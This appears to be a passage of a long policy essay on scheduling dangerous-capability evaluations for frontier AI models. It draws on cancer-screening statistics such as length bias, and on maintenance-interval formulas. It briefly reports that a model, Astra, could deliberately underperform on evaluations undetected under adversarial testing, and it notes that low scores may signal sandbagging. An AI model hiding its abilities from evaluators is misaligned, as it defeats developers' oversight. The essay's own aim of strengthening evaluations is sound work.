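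Part of the gap is probably because people skipped rounds. Only 26% of those invited attended every round, so many missed cancers were never tested for again. If none had been, the formula would give 40%, and the real figure lies between the two predictions. This is a weak check, because Jouve and colleagues estimated the sensitivity and sojourn time partly from the same interval cancers. Still, the formula was off by only six percentage points, even though one of its assumptions didn't hold in this programme.

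Jouve and colleagues concluded that the short sojourn time favoured yearly screening. The formula supports this. With it, a yearly test finds 67% of cases, almost as many as the 69% that a perfect test every two years would find.

### Which input matters most

A developer with money for one improvement could test more often, respond faster or build a better test. The next table starts from a sensitivity of 70%, independent misses and a two-month response, and halves one input at a time. Halving the miss rate means raising the sensitivity to 85%.

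| Mean window (months) | Test interval (months) | Starting chance | Halve the interval | Halve the response time | Halve the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 36% | 48% | 42% | 41% |
| 6 | 3 | 48% | 58% | 57% | 53% |
| 6 | 1 | 62% | 66% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 6 | 8% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| 2 | 3 | 14% | 21% | 24% | 17% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 30% | 41% | 27% |

With six-month windows, a developer that tests every six months gains most by testing more often. If it tests every three months, testing more often and responding faster help about equally, and if it tests every month, responding faster helps far more. On average, half an interval passes before a capability is first tested, and the response time is added to that. As a rough rule, the developer should shorten whichever delay is longer. With two-month windows, response time matters more, and it matters as much as the interval even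 when tests are six months apart.

Reducing the miss rate never gives the largest improvement in this table, but that result assumes that misses are independent. If tests always miss the same 30% of capabilities, a developer that tests monthly with six-month windows has a 46% chance of catching a capability in time. Testing twice as often raises that chance only to 48%, while halving the share that tests always miss raises it to 56%.

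Leaving a threat or model out of the schedule altogether has the same effect as a blind spot. British breast screening faced a similar choice after the pandemic, between inviting women more often and getting more of them to attend. *Recovery of the breast screening programme* estimated that screening every three years with 46% attendance would find 222 cancers per 10,000 women invited, over the ages 51 to 70. Screening every four years with 62% attendance would find 295, so the higher attendance more than made up for the longer interval.

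The mean window affects the result more than any of the three inputs in the table, because doubling it has the same effect as halving both the interval and the response time. In the row that starts at 48%, doubling the window would raise the chance to 68%. The developer can lengthen the window somewhat by lowering the alert threshold, but it may have estimated the window badly. Draisma and Rosmalen obtained mean sojourn times of 6.8, 8.2 and 11.6 years from the same prostate-cancer data, depending on the method. The largest estimate is 1.7 times the smallest. If a developer overestimated its window by that factor, a window it put at six months would really be three and a half months. Testing every three months with a perfect test would then have a 38% chance of catching the capability in time, instead of 56%.

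### When capabilities arrive with releases

All of these formulas assume that windows open at random times relative to the tests. This is reasonable for breast cancer screening, because when a tumour develops doesn't depend on the date of the next mammogram. But an AI company's training runs, tests and releases all follow from the same plans, so the assumption may not hold for AI.

Suppose new models arrive every three months and the company also tests every three months. If each window opens just before a test, a perfect test with a two-month response catches 72% of capabilities in time. If each window opens just after a test, the capability goes untested for three months and the chance is 43%. The formula's 56% is the average over all possible waits between a window opening and the next test, but this company's wait stays the same until somebody changes the dates. The company can do better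 than the average by choosing dates that shorten the wait, or by testing whenever a new model or checkpoint is ready.

The exponential distribution also fits badly when windows close on planned release dates. If a company usually takes about six months from the first warning signs to deployment, few windows close in the first two months. The formula for a fixed length is then more accurate, and testing every three months catches nearly everything in time, not the 56% given by the exponential formula. The exponential formula can also be too optimistic. If every window lasts two months and the response takes just as long, the same schedule catches nothing in time, but the formula gives 19%.

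Some capabilities may skip the warning range between one finished model and the next, leaving no window for tests of finished models to catch them. In the earlier example of a fourfold margin and eightfold steps, this happened in one crossing in three. If the developer tests only finished models, the 56% applies to the other two-thirds, and the overall chance of catching a capability in time falls to 38%.

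Monthly tests also bring less new information if the model changes only every three months. A new model gets its first test sooner, which helps, but two more runs of the same test on the same weights will mostly repeat the first result. The column for linked misses is therefore safer to use. Bova and colleagues add that a developer who sees only a few large jumps learns less about how danger grows with general progress, so its estimates can suddenly fall far behind. The estimate of $m$ would have the same problem.

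Finally, several capabilities may arrive with one model. If ten capabilities arose at separate, random times, a perfect test every three months would catch between five and six of them in time on average, and the chance of missing all ten would be about 1 in 4,000. If all ten came with the same model and had the same window, the average would be the same, but the chance of missing all ten would be 44%.

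## Why periodic testing mostly catches slowly developing risks

The chances in the previous section are averages over long and short windows. With a perfect test every three months and a two-month response, the developer in the example catches 56% of capabilities in time. These include all capabilities with windows longer than five months and none with windows shorter than two. Windows longer than five months make up 43% of all windows but 77% of those caught in time. A developer that estimates the typical window only from the capabilities it caught in time will therefore overestimate how long it has to respond.

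### How length bias arises

Suppose a developer runs a single test on a date unrelated to any capability's progress. That date is six times as likely to fall within a 12-month detection window as within a two-month one, because the longer window covers six times as many days. The test is therefore biased towards catching slowly developing capabilities, even if it is equally good at detecting fast and slow ones during their windows.

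The same bias affects measurements of physical length. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) recounts an example that the statistician David Cox published in 1969. To estimate the average length of textile fibres, testers gripped some with a pincer, removed the others and measured the ones they had gripped. The pincer was more likely to miss short fibres, so the estimate was too high.

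Let $m$ be the true mean window and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of window lengths. A single test finds windows in proportion to their length, so the mean window among the cases it finds is

$$\frac{E[S^2]}{E[S]} = \frac{m^2 + \sigma^2}{m} = m\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m^2}\right).$$

The ratio $\sigma/m$ is the *coefficient of variation*, which measures how much windows vary relative to their average. If all windows have the same length, the coefficient is 0 and there is no bias. For the exponential distribution used in the previous section, it is 1, so the average length of the windows that a single test finds is twice the true mean.

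### An example with fast and slow capabilities

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all windows last 12 months and half last two months. The mean across all windows is seven months and the standard deviation is five, so the mean among cases that a single test finds is $7 \times (1 + 25/49)$, or about 10.6 months.

Now suppose the developer runs a perfect test every six months, and leave the response time aside for the moment. Of 12 capabilities, six are slow and six are fast. Every 12-month window contains a test date, so the developer finds all six slow ones. A two-month window has a one-in-three chance of containing a test date, so on average it finds two of the six fast ones. Three quarters of its eight finds are slow, and their mean window is

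$$\frac{6 \times 12 + 2 \times 2}{8} = 9.5 \text{ months}.$$

All four misses are fast. The table repeats the calculation for other intervals.

| Test interval (months) | Share of all capabilities found | Slow share of those found | Mean window of those found (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 58% | 86% | 10.6 |
| 6 | 67% | 75% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 83% | 60% | 8.0 |
| 2 or less | 100% | 50% | 7.0 |

With a perfect test, the bias disappears once the interval between tests is no longer than the shortest window. An imperfect test can make the bias worse, because a later test can catch slow capabilities that an earlier one missed. If each six-monthly test has a sensitivity of 70% and misses are independent, the developer finds 91% of the slow capabilities and 23% of the fast ones. Slow capabilities then make up 80% of those found, up from 75% with a perfect test. If the test always misses the same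 30% of each group, the slow share stays at 75%.

The response time has a much larger effect. If safeguards take two months to put in place, a warning about a risk with a two-month window always comes too late, so every timely warning is about a risk with a 12-month window, however often the developer tests.

### Correcting for the bias

A developer can correct the average by weighting each case by 1 divided by its chance of being found. In the six-monthly example, slow cases have a weight of 1 and fast cases a weight of 3. The two fast cases found then count as six, and the weighted mean is $(6 \times 12 + 6 \times 2)/12$, or seven months, which is the true value.

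To use this method, the developer has to know how long each window lasted. Saved checkpoints can help show when a window opened. The developer should treat the release date it had planned before the warning as the closing date, because any delay it imposed after the warning made the window longer.

The correction fails for cases that had no chance of being found, because they never enter the sample and so can't be reweighted. Arratia and colleagues point out that different sets of lengths can look identical after size bias. Suppose another 12 capabilities jump over the warning range between one model and the next, so their windows have zero length. The true mean over all 24 capabilities falls to three and a half months, but the developer still has the same eight finds and the same corrected estimate of seven months.

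Periodic testing also can't find threats that nobody tests for, and it could miss abilities that a model hides. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. That was an adversarial test, so it doesn't show that Astra hides abilities in ordinary evaluations.

The correction can also fail when few capabilities arise. If there are only four, two slow and two fast, six-monthly tests have a 44% chance of missing both fast ones. The developer's data then contain only 12-month windows, so its corrected estimate is 12 months.

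### Evidence from cancer screening

Marvin Zelen noted in 1976 that the cancers a screening programme finds are a length-biased sample of all cancers. Kafadar and Prorok (2009), in *Effect of length biased sampling of unobserved sojourn times*, worked out how this affects survival figures. Doctors can observe how long a patient lives after diagnosis but not how long the tumour was detectable. If tumours that grow slowly before diagnosis also tend to grow slowly after it, patients with screen-detected cancers will live longer on average even if screening does nothing for them. This effect adds to lead-time bias.

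In a 2015 statistical model, biased sampling alone made the mean clinical duration (the time the disease lasts after the detectable phase without symptoms) up to 40% longer for cases found by screening than for other cases. The model allowed the test's sensitivity to vary with the sojourn time and with the number of earlier screens that had missed the tumour.

Length bias is also substantial in real screening data. *A stochastic model for calibrating the survival benefit of screen-detected cancers* (2012) used records from one arm of a large Swedish breast-screening trial and the service that followed it. Women with screen-detected cancers appeared to have a 57% lower risk of dying from breast cancer over 25 years, but the reduction was only 30% after correction for lead-time and length bias. The paper attributes 12% to lead-time bias and 15% to length bias, presumably in percentage points,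 since they add up to the 27-point gap.

It is harder to show that screen-detected tumours look less dangerous because they grow slowly. Tumours might also become more aggressive as they grow, in which case screening finds them at a better stage. *Breast screening, prognostic factors and survival*, another analysis of Swedish data, supports that second explanation. It removed most of the length bias by leaving out cancers from the first screening round, and found that tumour size alone could account for the remaining difference in malignancy. *Age-specific differences in tumour characteristics between screen-detected and non-screen-detected breast cancers*, which covers Sweden from 2008 to 2017, found that tumours with a better prognosis were more often screen-detected. Adjusting for size and spread weakened this association somewhat but did not remove it, so both explanations may be partly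 right.

Length bias doesn't explain every apparent benefit of screening. In *Association of cancer screening and residing in a coal-polluted East Asian region*, 21% of patients with screen-detected lung cancer died within five years, compared with 58% of those diagnosed through symptoms. For length bias to account for the whole gap, some group of tumours would have to be eight times as likely to be found by screening and eight times less likely to kill, which the paper describes as highly unlikely. In *Hepatocellular Carcinoma Screening in a Contemporary Cohort of At-Risk Patients*, correcting for length bias reduced the apparent benefit of liver-cancer screening but didn't eliminate it. Catalog of Bias describes a study of oesophageal cancer in which the correction made no further difference.

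Periodic tests of AI over-represent capabilities with long detection windows, whether or not fast-developing capabilities do more harm. The argument about survival also has to assume that they do. This holds in breast cancer, where aggressive tumours grow faster and often surface between screenings, as Berry (2008) explains in *The screening mammography paradox*. Nobody has enough cases to check whether it holds for AI, though a fast-developing capability does leave defenders less time to prepare.

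Berry treats *overdiagnosis* as an extreme form of length bias, in which screening finds a tumour that grows so slowly it would never have killed the patient. The AI counterpart would be a capability that stays just above the alert threshold for years and never becomes dangerous. Periodic tests would catch it very easily, and a developer might count the detection as a success.

### How a good record can lead to longer intervals

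If the developer in the example tested every nine months, it would still find every slow capability, but its chance of finding a fast one would fall from 33% to 22%. It might reasonably conclude that testing this often was enough, because the eight capabilities it has found have a mean window of nine and a half months. On the new schedule, the mean window among its finds would rise to 10.2 months, which would make the longer interval seem safe. The developer could learn otherwise only from interval cases, some of which may never be discovered.

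The exponential distribution gives a similar result. In the previous section's example, the true mean window is six months, the test is perfect and a response takes two months. The windows that produce timely warnings average 10.5 months if the developer tests every six months, 9.4 if every three months and 8.5 if every month. So even a developer that tests monthly would overestimate the mean window by about 40% if it relied on its record of timely warnings.

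The first round of a new test is especially misleading because it picks up slowly developing capabilities that have been detectable for a long time. In the example with two kinds of window, the capabilities found in the first round have a mean window of 10.6 months, compared with 9.5 months in later six-monthly rounds. *Histopathologic indicators of breast cancer biology* says screening theory predicts that length bias is greatest in the first round and may be almost gone by the third if the interval is short. The paper's own patients didn't clearly show this, perhaps because more than half of the later cases came from the second round. A developer estimating the typical window would still do well to exclude a new test's first-round findings.

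There is no public evidence that a company has lengthened its testing interval because of a biased record. Anthropic lengthened its interval in October 2024 to avoid rushed elicitation. But in its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale. It had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time. That was a sensible judgement in 2024, but people had only been able to observe improvement in abilities that existing tests could track, so sudden gains in other abilities may have been under-represented in the record.

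### Do past warnings fit the pattern?

If length bias affects the public record, most successful warnings should concern capabilities that developed slowly, and capabilities that developed quickly should be discovered late or through incidents. But only a handful of cases are public, and they come mainly from two companies.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts the company's June 2025 warning that its models were approaching High biological capability, the level below Critical in its framework. Before a model reached High, OpenAI also described the safeguards it was preparing. The post doesn't give the date a model reached High, so the length of the window can't be calculated from it. In November 2026, 17 months after the warning, OpenAI was still running separate tests for High and Critical biological capabilities.

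The warning about AI research was also gradual. In late 2025 Anthropic noted that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It said the same about Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though it determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. METR later found that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, about eight months after Anthropic first reported the difficulty. Anthropic rewrote its policy in between, so the two thresholds may not be the same.

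In cybersecurity, events moved faster. In February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company deployed its first model treated as High. On 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was already at the Critical level. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level and released the model two days later. Outsiders therefore had four weeks between the warning and the release, and OpenAI had to delay parts of the work to give them even that. OpenAI itself had no lead time, because it was already using Astra and had to pause activities that didn't meet its new security requirements.

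The break-in at Hugging Face came to light as an incident, without a threshold warning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats it as a separate development from the Astra finding. It only partly fits the description of an interval case, because OpenAI had already rated earlier models High for cybersecurity and so knew that they could hack. The incident revealed at least as much about how its models behaved as about what they could do. Claude Mythos Preview, discussed earlier, is another fast case in cybersecurity.

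The pattern is roughly what length bias would produce, but the evidence is extremely weak because the same pattern is almost as likely without it. If we count the biology and AI-research warnings as slow and the Astra warning as fast, two of the three cases are slow. If half of all capabilities are slow and tests have no length bias, the chance of getting two slow cases out of three is 38%. If length bias raises the slow share to three quarters, as in the worked example, the chance is 42%.

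The difference may also partly reflect faster progress in every field, since the biology warning dates from 2025 and the Astra warning from 2026. The companies also didn't warn at comparable points. OpenAI gave its biology warning when models were approaching a threshold, and its Astra warning when a model might already have passed one. Anthropic has since reworded its thresholds for AI research (in April 2026) and for new chemical and biological weapons (in May).

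The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic assessed cyber abilities without a formal threshold at any of its safety levels, so no Anthropic model could be recorded as crossing one, however fast those abilities grew at that time. This gap is unrelated to window length, but it leaves out cases from the field that seems to have moved fastest, so it would make capabilities in the record appear to develop more slowly than they did.

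### Tests tied to each new model

If a developer tests every model before anyone uses it, however, every window contains at least one test, no matter how short the window is. Even a capability that skips the warning range is tested for before deployment, though by then the model is already past the danger threshold.

With a perfect test, this eliminates length bias in detection. With an imperfect one, some bias remains because a slow capability is tested in several successive models. Suppose a new model arrives every three months and each test has a sensitivity of 70%, with independent misses. A slow capability with a 12-month window is tested four times and a fast one with a two-month window is tested once, so the developer finds 99% of the slow capabilities and 70% of the fast ones. Slow capabilities make up 59% of those it finds, compared with 80% if it runs the same test every six months.

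The reply holds only if the developer tests everything before use, including internal use, small updates and new tools for old models. Suppose half of the fast capabilities arrive with updates that the developer considers too small to retest. It then finds only 35% of the fast capabilities, but it loses few of the slow ones, because their windows also include larger releases that it does test. Slow capabilities rise to 74% of those it finds, almost the same share as with a perfect test every six months.

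A warning before release can still come too late for safeguards to be ready. If a capability develops slowly, an earlier model may have already set off an alert, which gives the developer months to prepare. If it develops quickly, the test before release is often the only warning, and the developer may have to postpone the release.

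## Choosing the test interval and the triggers

A developer that tests every model before anyone uses it must still decide what else should prompt a test. The trigger can be a fixed interval of time, growth in effective compute, an event in the model's development, or a jump in the model's general ability.

| Trigger | What prompts a test | What it catches well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
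| Calendar | A set time since the last test | Gains nobody planned for, such as better tools for an old model | A fast rise between two dates |
| Effective compute | Growth by a set multiple, such as fourfold | Faster progress from larger training runs | Gains from post-training, tools and more computation at the time of use |
| Development event | The end of a training run, first internal use or release | A new model that nobody has used yet | Abilities that appear partway through training, gains after release, updates that staff consider minor |
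| Jump in general ability | An unusual rise in benchmark scores or fall in loss | An unexpectedly strong model, while training continues | A narrow ability, or slow growth in small steps |

Testing at fixed intervals doesn't require anyone to judge whether a change is big enough to count, but the other triggers do. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers exempt training runs below a certain amount of computation, unless the model is specialised (such as one trained mainly on biological sequences). Staff also look for signs that a run may produce a large gain in capability, such as a new architecture or a planned launch in the company's top series. These forecasts can be wrong. Kimi K3.1 Pro far outscored its predecessor at hacking, although Moonshot's staff might have expected it to be weak because they had removed cyberattack material from its training data.

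A jump trigger can miss slow growth if staff compare each model only with the one before. In the earlier example, six four-point updates never prompted a retest. Measuring the gain since the last *full test* would have prompted one at the second update, when the score was 46%. An unexpectedly low score can also be a reason to test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it may point to a faulty test or a model that is underperforming on purpose.

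The simplest way to combine the triggers is to test whenever any one of them fires, or when a set maximum time has passed since the last test.

### Converting compute into months

If effective compute grows $g$-fold a year, a $k$-fold increase takes

$$12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln g} \text{ months}.$$

The table applies this to a fourfold trigger. For the last column, we assume that the detectable window also covers exactly a fourfold increase, that the test is perfect, and that a response takes two months.

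| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months for a fourfold increase | Chance of catching the capability in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7.2 | 72% |
| 30-fold | 4.9 | 59% |
| 100-fold | 3.6 | 45% |

A compute trigger makes tests more frequent when compute grows faster, which a calendar can't do, so every window in the table still contains one test. But the response still takes two months, which uses up more of each window as growth accelerates. A company that keeps a fourfold trigger as this happens has a worse schedule than before, even though its policy looks just as strict.

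The developer also has to estimate effective compute, because part of it comes from better algorithms. If staff believe effective compute grows tenfold a year when it grows thirtyfold, they will run the next test more than two months late.

A more serious problem is that models can improve with little or no extra training. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". Davidson and colleagues estimate that a single addition, such as better prompting, can improve a model by more than the step a fourfold trigger is meant to catch. The trigger won't detect that improvement.

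Extra computation at the time of use has a similar effect. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in one attempt out of 20 (an invented figure), and a program can check whether each attempt worked. A user who runs 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success, with no change in the training computation. A developer could try to add these gains to its estimate of effective compute, but it would need to test the model to measure them. It is easier to treat new tools and larger computation budgets at the time of use as separate triggers.

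### Automated tests first, expert tests after an alarm

Expert tests are too slow and expensive to run as often as the triggers fire. A common solution is to run cheap automated tests on many checkpoints and send a checkpoint to experts only if the results suggest a dangerous capability. Breast screening works in a similar way, with biopsies only for the few people whose mammograms look suspicious.

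In this example, whose figures are all invented, a company saves 50 checkpoints a year. An automated test costs \$2,000, detects 90% of dangerous capabilities and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless checkpoints. An expert test costs \$100,000, detects 80% and raises a false alarm on 2%. If the two tests err independently, both will flag $0.9 \times 0.8 = 72\%$ of dangerous capabilities and $0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.1\%$ of harmless checkpoints.

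The next table compares testing schedules for a mean window of six months and a two-month response, using the formula from the earlier section on catching a capability in time. The lower figure in the last column applies if repeated tests always miss the same capabilities, and the higher one applies if each test misses independently. The costs and false alarms are for a year in which no checkpoint has the capability.

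| Schedule | Sensitivity per run | Chance of a false alarm in the year | Yearly cost | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test on every checkpoint | 90% | 92% | \$100,000 | 63–70% |
| Expert test every three months | 80% | 8% | \$400,000 | 45–51% |
| Expert test on every checkpoint | 80% | 64% | \$5 million | 56–70% |
| Automated, then expert after an alarm | 72% | 5% | \$350,000 | 51–69% |

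The two-stage schedule costs slightly less than quarterly expert tests. Although each run is less sensitive, it catches at least as many capabilities in time because the wait before the first test is short. The automated test alone catches even more, but it would give at least one false alarm almost every year, and usually more than one.

The company could lower the threshold of the automated alarm, which would then detect 98% of capabilities but give false alarms on 20% of harmless checkpoints. The combined sensitivity would rise to 78%, but experts would have to look at ten harmless checkpoints a year instead of two or three, and the yearly cost would rise to \$1.1 million.

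If experts fail to confirm an alarm, the company would be wrong to treat the checkpoint as cleared. Suppose staff thought before testing that there was a 10% chance that the checkpoint had the capability. An automated alarm raises that chance to 67%. If the expert test then finds nothing, the chance falls to 29%, which is still almost three times the starting figure, because the expert test misses one capability in five. If the automated test had raised no alarm, the chance would have fallen to about 1%.

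That 1% depends on the assumed sensitivity of 90%. If the automated test measures the wrong thing, no alarm will reach the experts. A company can check for this by sending the experts a few checkpoints that raised no alarm. OpenAI uses expert-led "deep dives" in roughly this way, to make sure its automated tests measure the right things.

### What false alarms cost

Testing more often catches more capabilities in time but produces more false alarms. *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* describes the same tradeoff in medicine, where more frequent tests miss fewer cases but wrongly alarm more women. With the expert test above, testing monthly instead of quarterly raises the share of capabilities caught in time from 51% to 64%, if misses are independent, and raises the chance of at least one false alarm in a year from 8% to 22%.

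The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. A further test takes money and a few weeks of experts' time, but a halt is far more expensive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. When an alarm could lead to a pause, staff have a strong motive to explain it away.

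A company can also adopt safeguards before it knows whether it needs them. OpenAI did this with Astra when it paused some activities before confirming that the model was at the Critical level. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before deployment, so the company could not wait until release to add them. Acting on the unconfirmed warning gave it 26 more days of protection than waiting for confirmation would have. If Astra had turned out to be below the Critical level, OpenAI would have disrupted its work unnecessarily for nearly four weeks.

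Let $p$ be the probability that the model has the capability, $L$ the harm to be expected from waiting if it does, and $C$ the cost of precautions if it doesn't. Acting before confirmation is worthwhile if

$$pL > (1-p)\,C.$$

After an automated alarm, when the figure is 67%, precautions are worthwhile if the expected harm is more than half their cost. After the experts find nothing, the figure is 29%, and the expected harm has to be more than about two and a half times the cost. Nobody can put a firm number on $L$ for a severe cyberattack, but the comparison favours starting with precautions that are cheap and easy to reverse. The Frontier Model Forum mentions giving only essential teams access until safeguards are in place, a restriction a company can undo in a day.

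### Should a higher risk mean more frequent tests?

In 1993, the screening statistician Marvin Zelen treated the timing of examinations as an optimisation problem. He assigned one value to a case found at an examination and another to a case that surfaced between examinations, then looked for the examination dates that gave the best total value. A National Cancer Institute project on such models at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, listed in the grant database Grantome, was expected to make screening more effective and save considerable money.

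*Mass Screening Models for Contagious Diseases with No Latent Period* proves that equal spacing is optimal in its model when the test is perfect. When the test is imperfect, a person with a clean result may still have the disease. A later method that Zelen helped develop therefore sets a maximum for the probability that a person has an undetected disease, and schedules the next examination for when the probability reaches that maximum.

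Applied to AI with invented figures, suppose there is a 2% chance each month that a window opens, and the developer wants the probability of an undetected open window to stay below 10%. Starting from certainty that no window is open, it reaches 10% after 5.3 months. A clean result from a test with 70% sensitivity then lowers the probability to about 3%, not to zero, so the next test is due after only 3.6 months. If the monthly chance were 5%, the first test would be due after 2.1 months. (For simplicity, this ignores windows that close in the meantime.)

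The monthly chance matters a great deal in this method, but doctors disagree about whether it should. *Determinants of Cancer Screening Frequency* (Frame and Frame, 1998) argues that the interval should depend only on how fast a disease progresses and how sensitive the test is. Its example is high cholesterol. Up to a quarter of American adults have it, but doctors test for it only every four or five years because it takes 20 to 40 years to cause serious disease. *The influence of disease risk on the optimal time interval between screens* (O'Mahony, van Rosmalen and colleagues, 2015) concludes from a cost-effectiveness model that people at higher risk of cancer should be screened more often.

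The two positions answer different questions. Frame and Frame hold constant the *share* of cases that screening misses, and that share doesn't depend on how common the disease is. The number of missed cases does. A cost calculation makes the difference clear. If a test costs $c$, windows open at a rate of $\lambda$ a month, and each month of delay in detecting one costs $H$, then testing every $T$ months costs $c/T$ a month and the delays cost $\lambda H T/2$. The total is lowest at

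$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda H}}.$$

Quadrupling the risk therefore halves the best interval. O'Mahony and colleagues' position seems the better guide for AI, because one missed capability could cause severe harm, and even a low miss rate could mean several misses if many capabilities emerge. A developer whose model scores 38% on a test with an alert threshold of 40% should test again sooner than one whose model scores 10%.

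Frame and Frame compared their formula with data from large cervical screening programmes and found that more frequent screening brought less benefit than the formula predicted. Either repeated tests kept missing the same cases, or the remaining cases progressed faster. Earlier sections gave reasons to expect both in tests of AI, so testing AI more often may also help less than the formula predicts.

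### The half-window rule

As a rule of thumb, maintenance engineers inspect equipment at intervals of about half the *P-F interval*, which is the time between the first detectable fault ("potential failure") and the breakdown ("functional failure"). In an example from IDCON's *Guidelines for Frequency of Preventive Maintenance Inspections*, a pump takes 14 days to go from a detectable fault to a breakdown, so engineers inspect it every seven days to leave time to plan the repair.

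Testing at intervals of half the window puts two tests in each window, and the earlier one always falls in the first half. If the test is perfect and the response takes no more than half the window, this rule catches everything in time. The next table shows what happens when those conditions don't hold, assuming windows of exactly 26 weeks, tests every 13 weeks and independent misses.

| Response time (weeks) | Perfect test | 90% sensitivity | 70% sensitivity |
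|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 6.5 | 100% | 95% | 81% |
| 13 | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| 19.5 | 50% | 45% | 35% |

So the rule is too lax when the response is slow or the test misses often. It is also too lax when even a small chance of failure is unacceptable. For failures that threaten safety, NAVAIR, the US Navy's aircraft command, calculates the number of inspections from a target. If each inspection detects the fault with probability $b$ and misses are independent, $n$ inspections all miss it with probability $(1-b)^n$. Setting that equal to the acceptable probability of failure, $P_a$, gives

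$$n = \frac{\ln P_a}{\ln(1-b)}.$$

NAVAIR then divides the window by $n$. Frame and Frame use the same equation for cancer, with the share missed equal to $(1-b)^{W/T}$.

Reliabilityweb's *RCM On-Condition Task Interval Determination* applies the formula to a structure held together by 12 hidden bolts. The structure may collapse, perhaps killing someone, about two years after the first bolt starts to loosen. An inspector has a 90% chance of noticing a loose bolt, and the owner accepts a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. The formula gives five inspections in the two years, or one every 0.4 years, a fifth of the window instead of half.

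The bolt example depends on five independent inspections, whereas repeated AI tests may all miss a capability for the same reason. Reliabilityweb also says it is hard to imagine anyone choosing an inspection with less than a 75% chance of detecting a fault, but a dangerous-capability test's chance of detection might be lower than that.

NAVAIR's formula leaves out the response time. The *P-F Interval Calculator* from Sensemore, a company that sells machine-monitoring equipment, subtracts the response time from the window before dividing by the number of detections wanted. Together, the two formulas give an interval for AI tests.

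### Setting the interval step by step

Medical planners sometimes set a target first and then work out what testing would meet it. *Precision Science on Incidence and Progression of Early-Detected Small Breast Invasive Cancers* calculates that screening every two years can keep interval cancers below 40% of the number expected without screening, if the test has a sensitivity of at least 80%. Keeping them below 30% at the same interval would require a nearly perfect test for every type of tumour. A developer can do the same. The example below uses an invented window of 26 weeks, the fast response time of 7 weeks estimated earlier, a sensitivity of 70% and a target of catching 90% of capabilities in time.

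1. **Estimate the window, $W$, from the short end of the plausible range.** NAVAIR uses the shortest window in the range when safety is at stake, because an average would leave the fastest failures uncovered. In the example, $W$ is 26 weeks.

2. **Subtract the response time, $R$.** This leaves $26 - 7 = 19$ weeks in which a test can start and still give warning in time. If nothing is left, no interval will work. The developer then has to respond faster, find an earlier warning sign or delay deployment.

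3. **Work out how many tests the remaining time must contain.** Take the smallest whole number $n$ for which $(1-b)^n$ is no more than the acceptable chance of a miss. One test misses 30% and two miss 9%, so $n$ is 2. If the sensitivity is uncertain, use a low estimate, as NAVAIR does.

4. **Divide to get the interval:**

$$T = \frac{W - R}{n} = \frac{19}{2} = 9.5 \text{ weeks}.$$

5. **Allow for a blind spot.** If there is a 5% chance that the test can't detect the capability at all, and the 70% applies only when it can, the overall chance falls from 91% to 86%. Three tests would raise it to 92%, with an interval of a little over six weeks. With a 20% chance of a blind spot, as in the earlier example, no interval could reach the target.

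6. **Turn the interval into triggers.** Make $T$ the longest gap allowed on the calendar and set the compute trigger to match. If effective compute grows $g$-fold a year and $T$ is in weeks, the matching multiple is $g^{T/52}$. For 30-fold growth and 9.5 weeks, that is a 1.9-fold increase. Add tests before first internal use and release, after new tools or larger budgets for use, and after any unusual jump.

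The table repeats steps 2 to 4 for other windows, with the fast and slow response times from the earlier section. It keeps the 70% sensitivity and the 90% target but leaves out blind spots.

| Window (weeks) | Half-window rule | Interval with a 7-week response | Interval with a 17-week response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6.5 weeks | 3 weeks | None works |
| 26 | 13 weeks | 9.5 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
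| 39 | 19.5 weeks | 16 weeks | 11 weeks |

The short end of the range in step 1 matters because some windows may close before the developer can respond. If windows vary as the exponential distribution assumes, with a *mean* of 26 weeks, a seven-week response puts the ceiling at 76%, below the 90% target. The procedure therefore suits developers whose windows are fairly predictable, perhaps because planned release dates close them. If 5% of windows are shorter than the chosen $W$, the developer needs a 95% chance of catching the rest to reach about 90% overall.

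Berneski's *Deriving Task Periodicities Within Reliability Centered Maintenance (RCM)* advises engineers to revise their intervals as failure data come in. A developer should shorten its interval when ability starts doubling faster, when a rehearsal shows that safeguards take longer than planned, or when a retest with better tools reveals an ability that the original test missed. An interval case or a score just below the alert threshold should prompt an immediate review. If tests often slip because staff are busy with a release, the developer can use Sensemore's remedy of planning for one more detection than the formula requires. In the 26-week example, that means testing about every six weeks.

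NAVAIR allows planners to group inspections for convenience, but not to postpone a safety inspection beyond its calculated interval. An equivalent rule for AI would let a company move a test earlier to coincide with a release, but not delay it past its due date to wait for the next release.

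## What testing cadence company frameworks and laws require

Few AI companies now promise to test at fixed intervals, and the main laws in Europe and the United States don't require it. Most deadlines in force are for reports, and a company can often meet them without running a new test.

### Anthropic's change from test dates to report dates

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It also required a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that a model just below the alarm level would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Because the buffer was larger than the fourfold test interval, at least one test would fall inside it.

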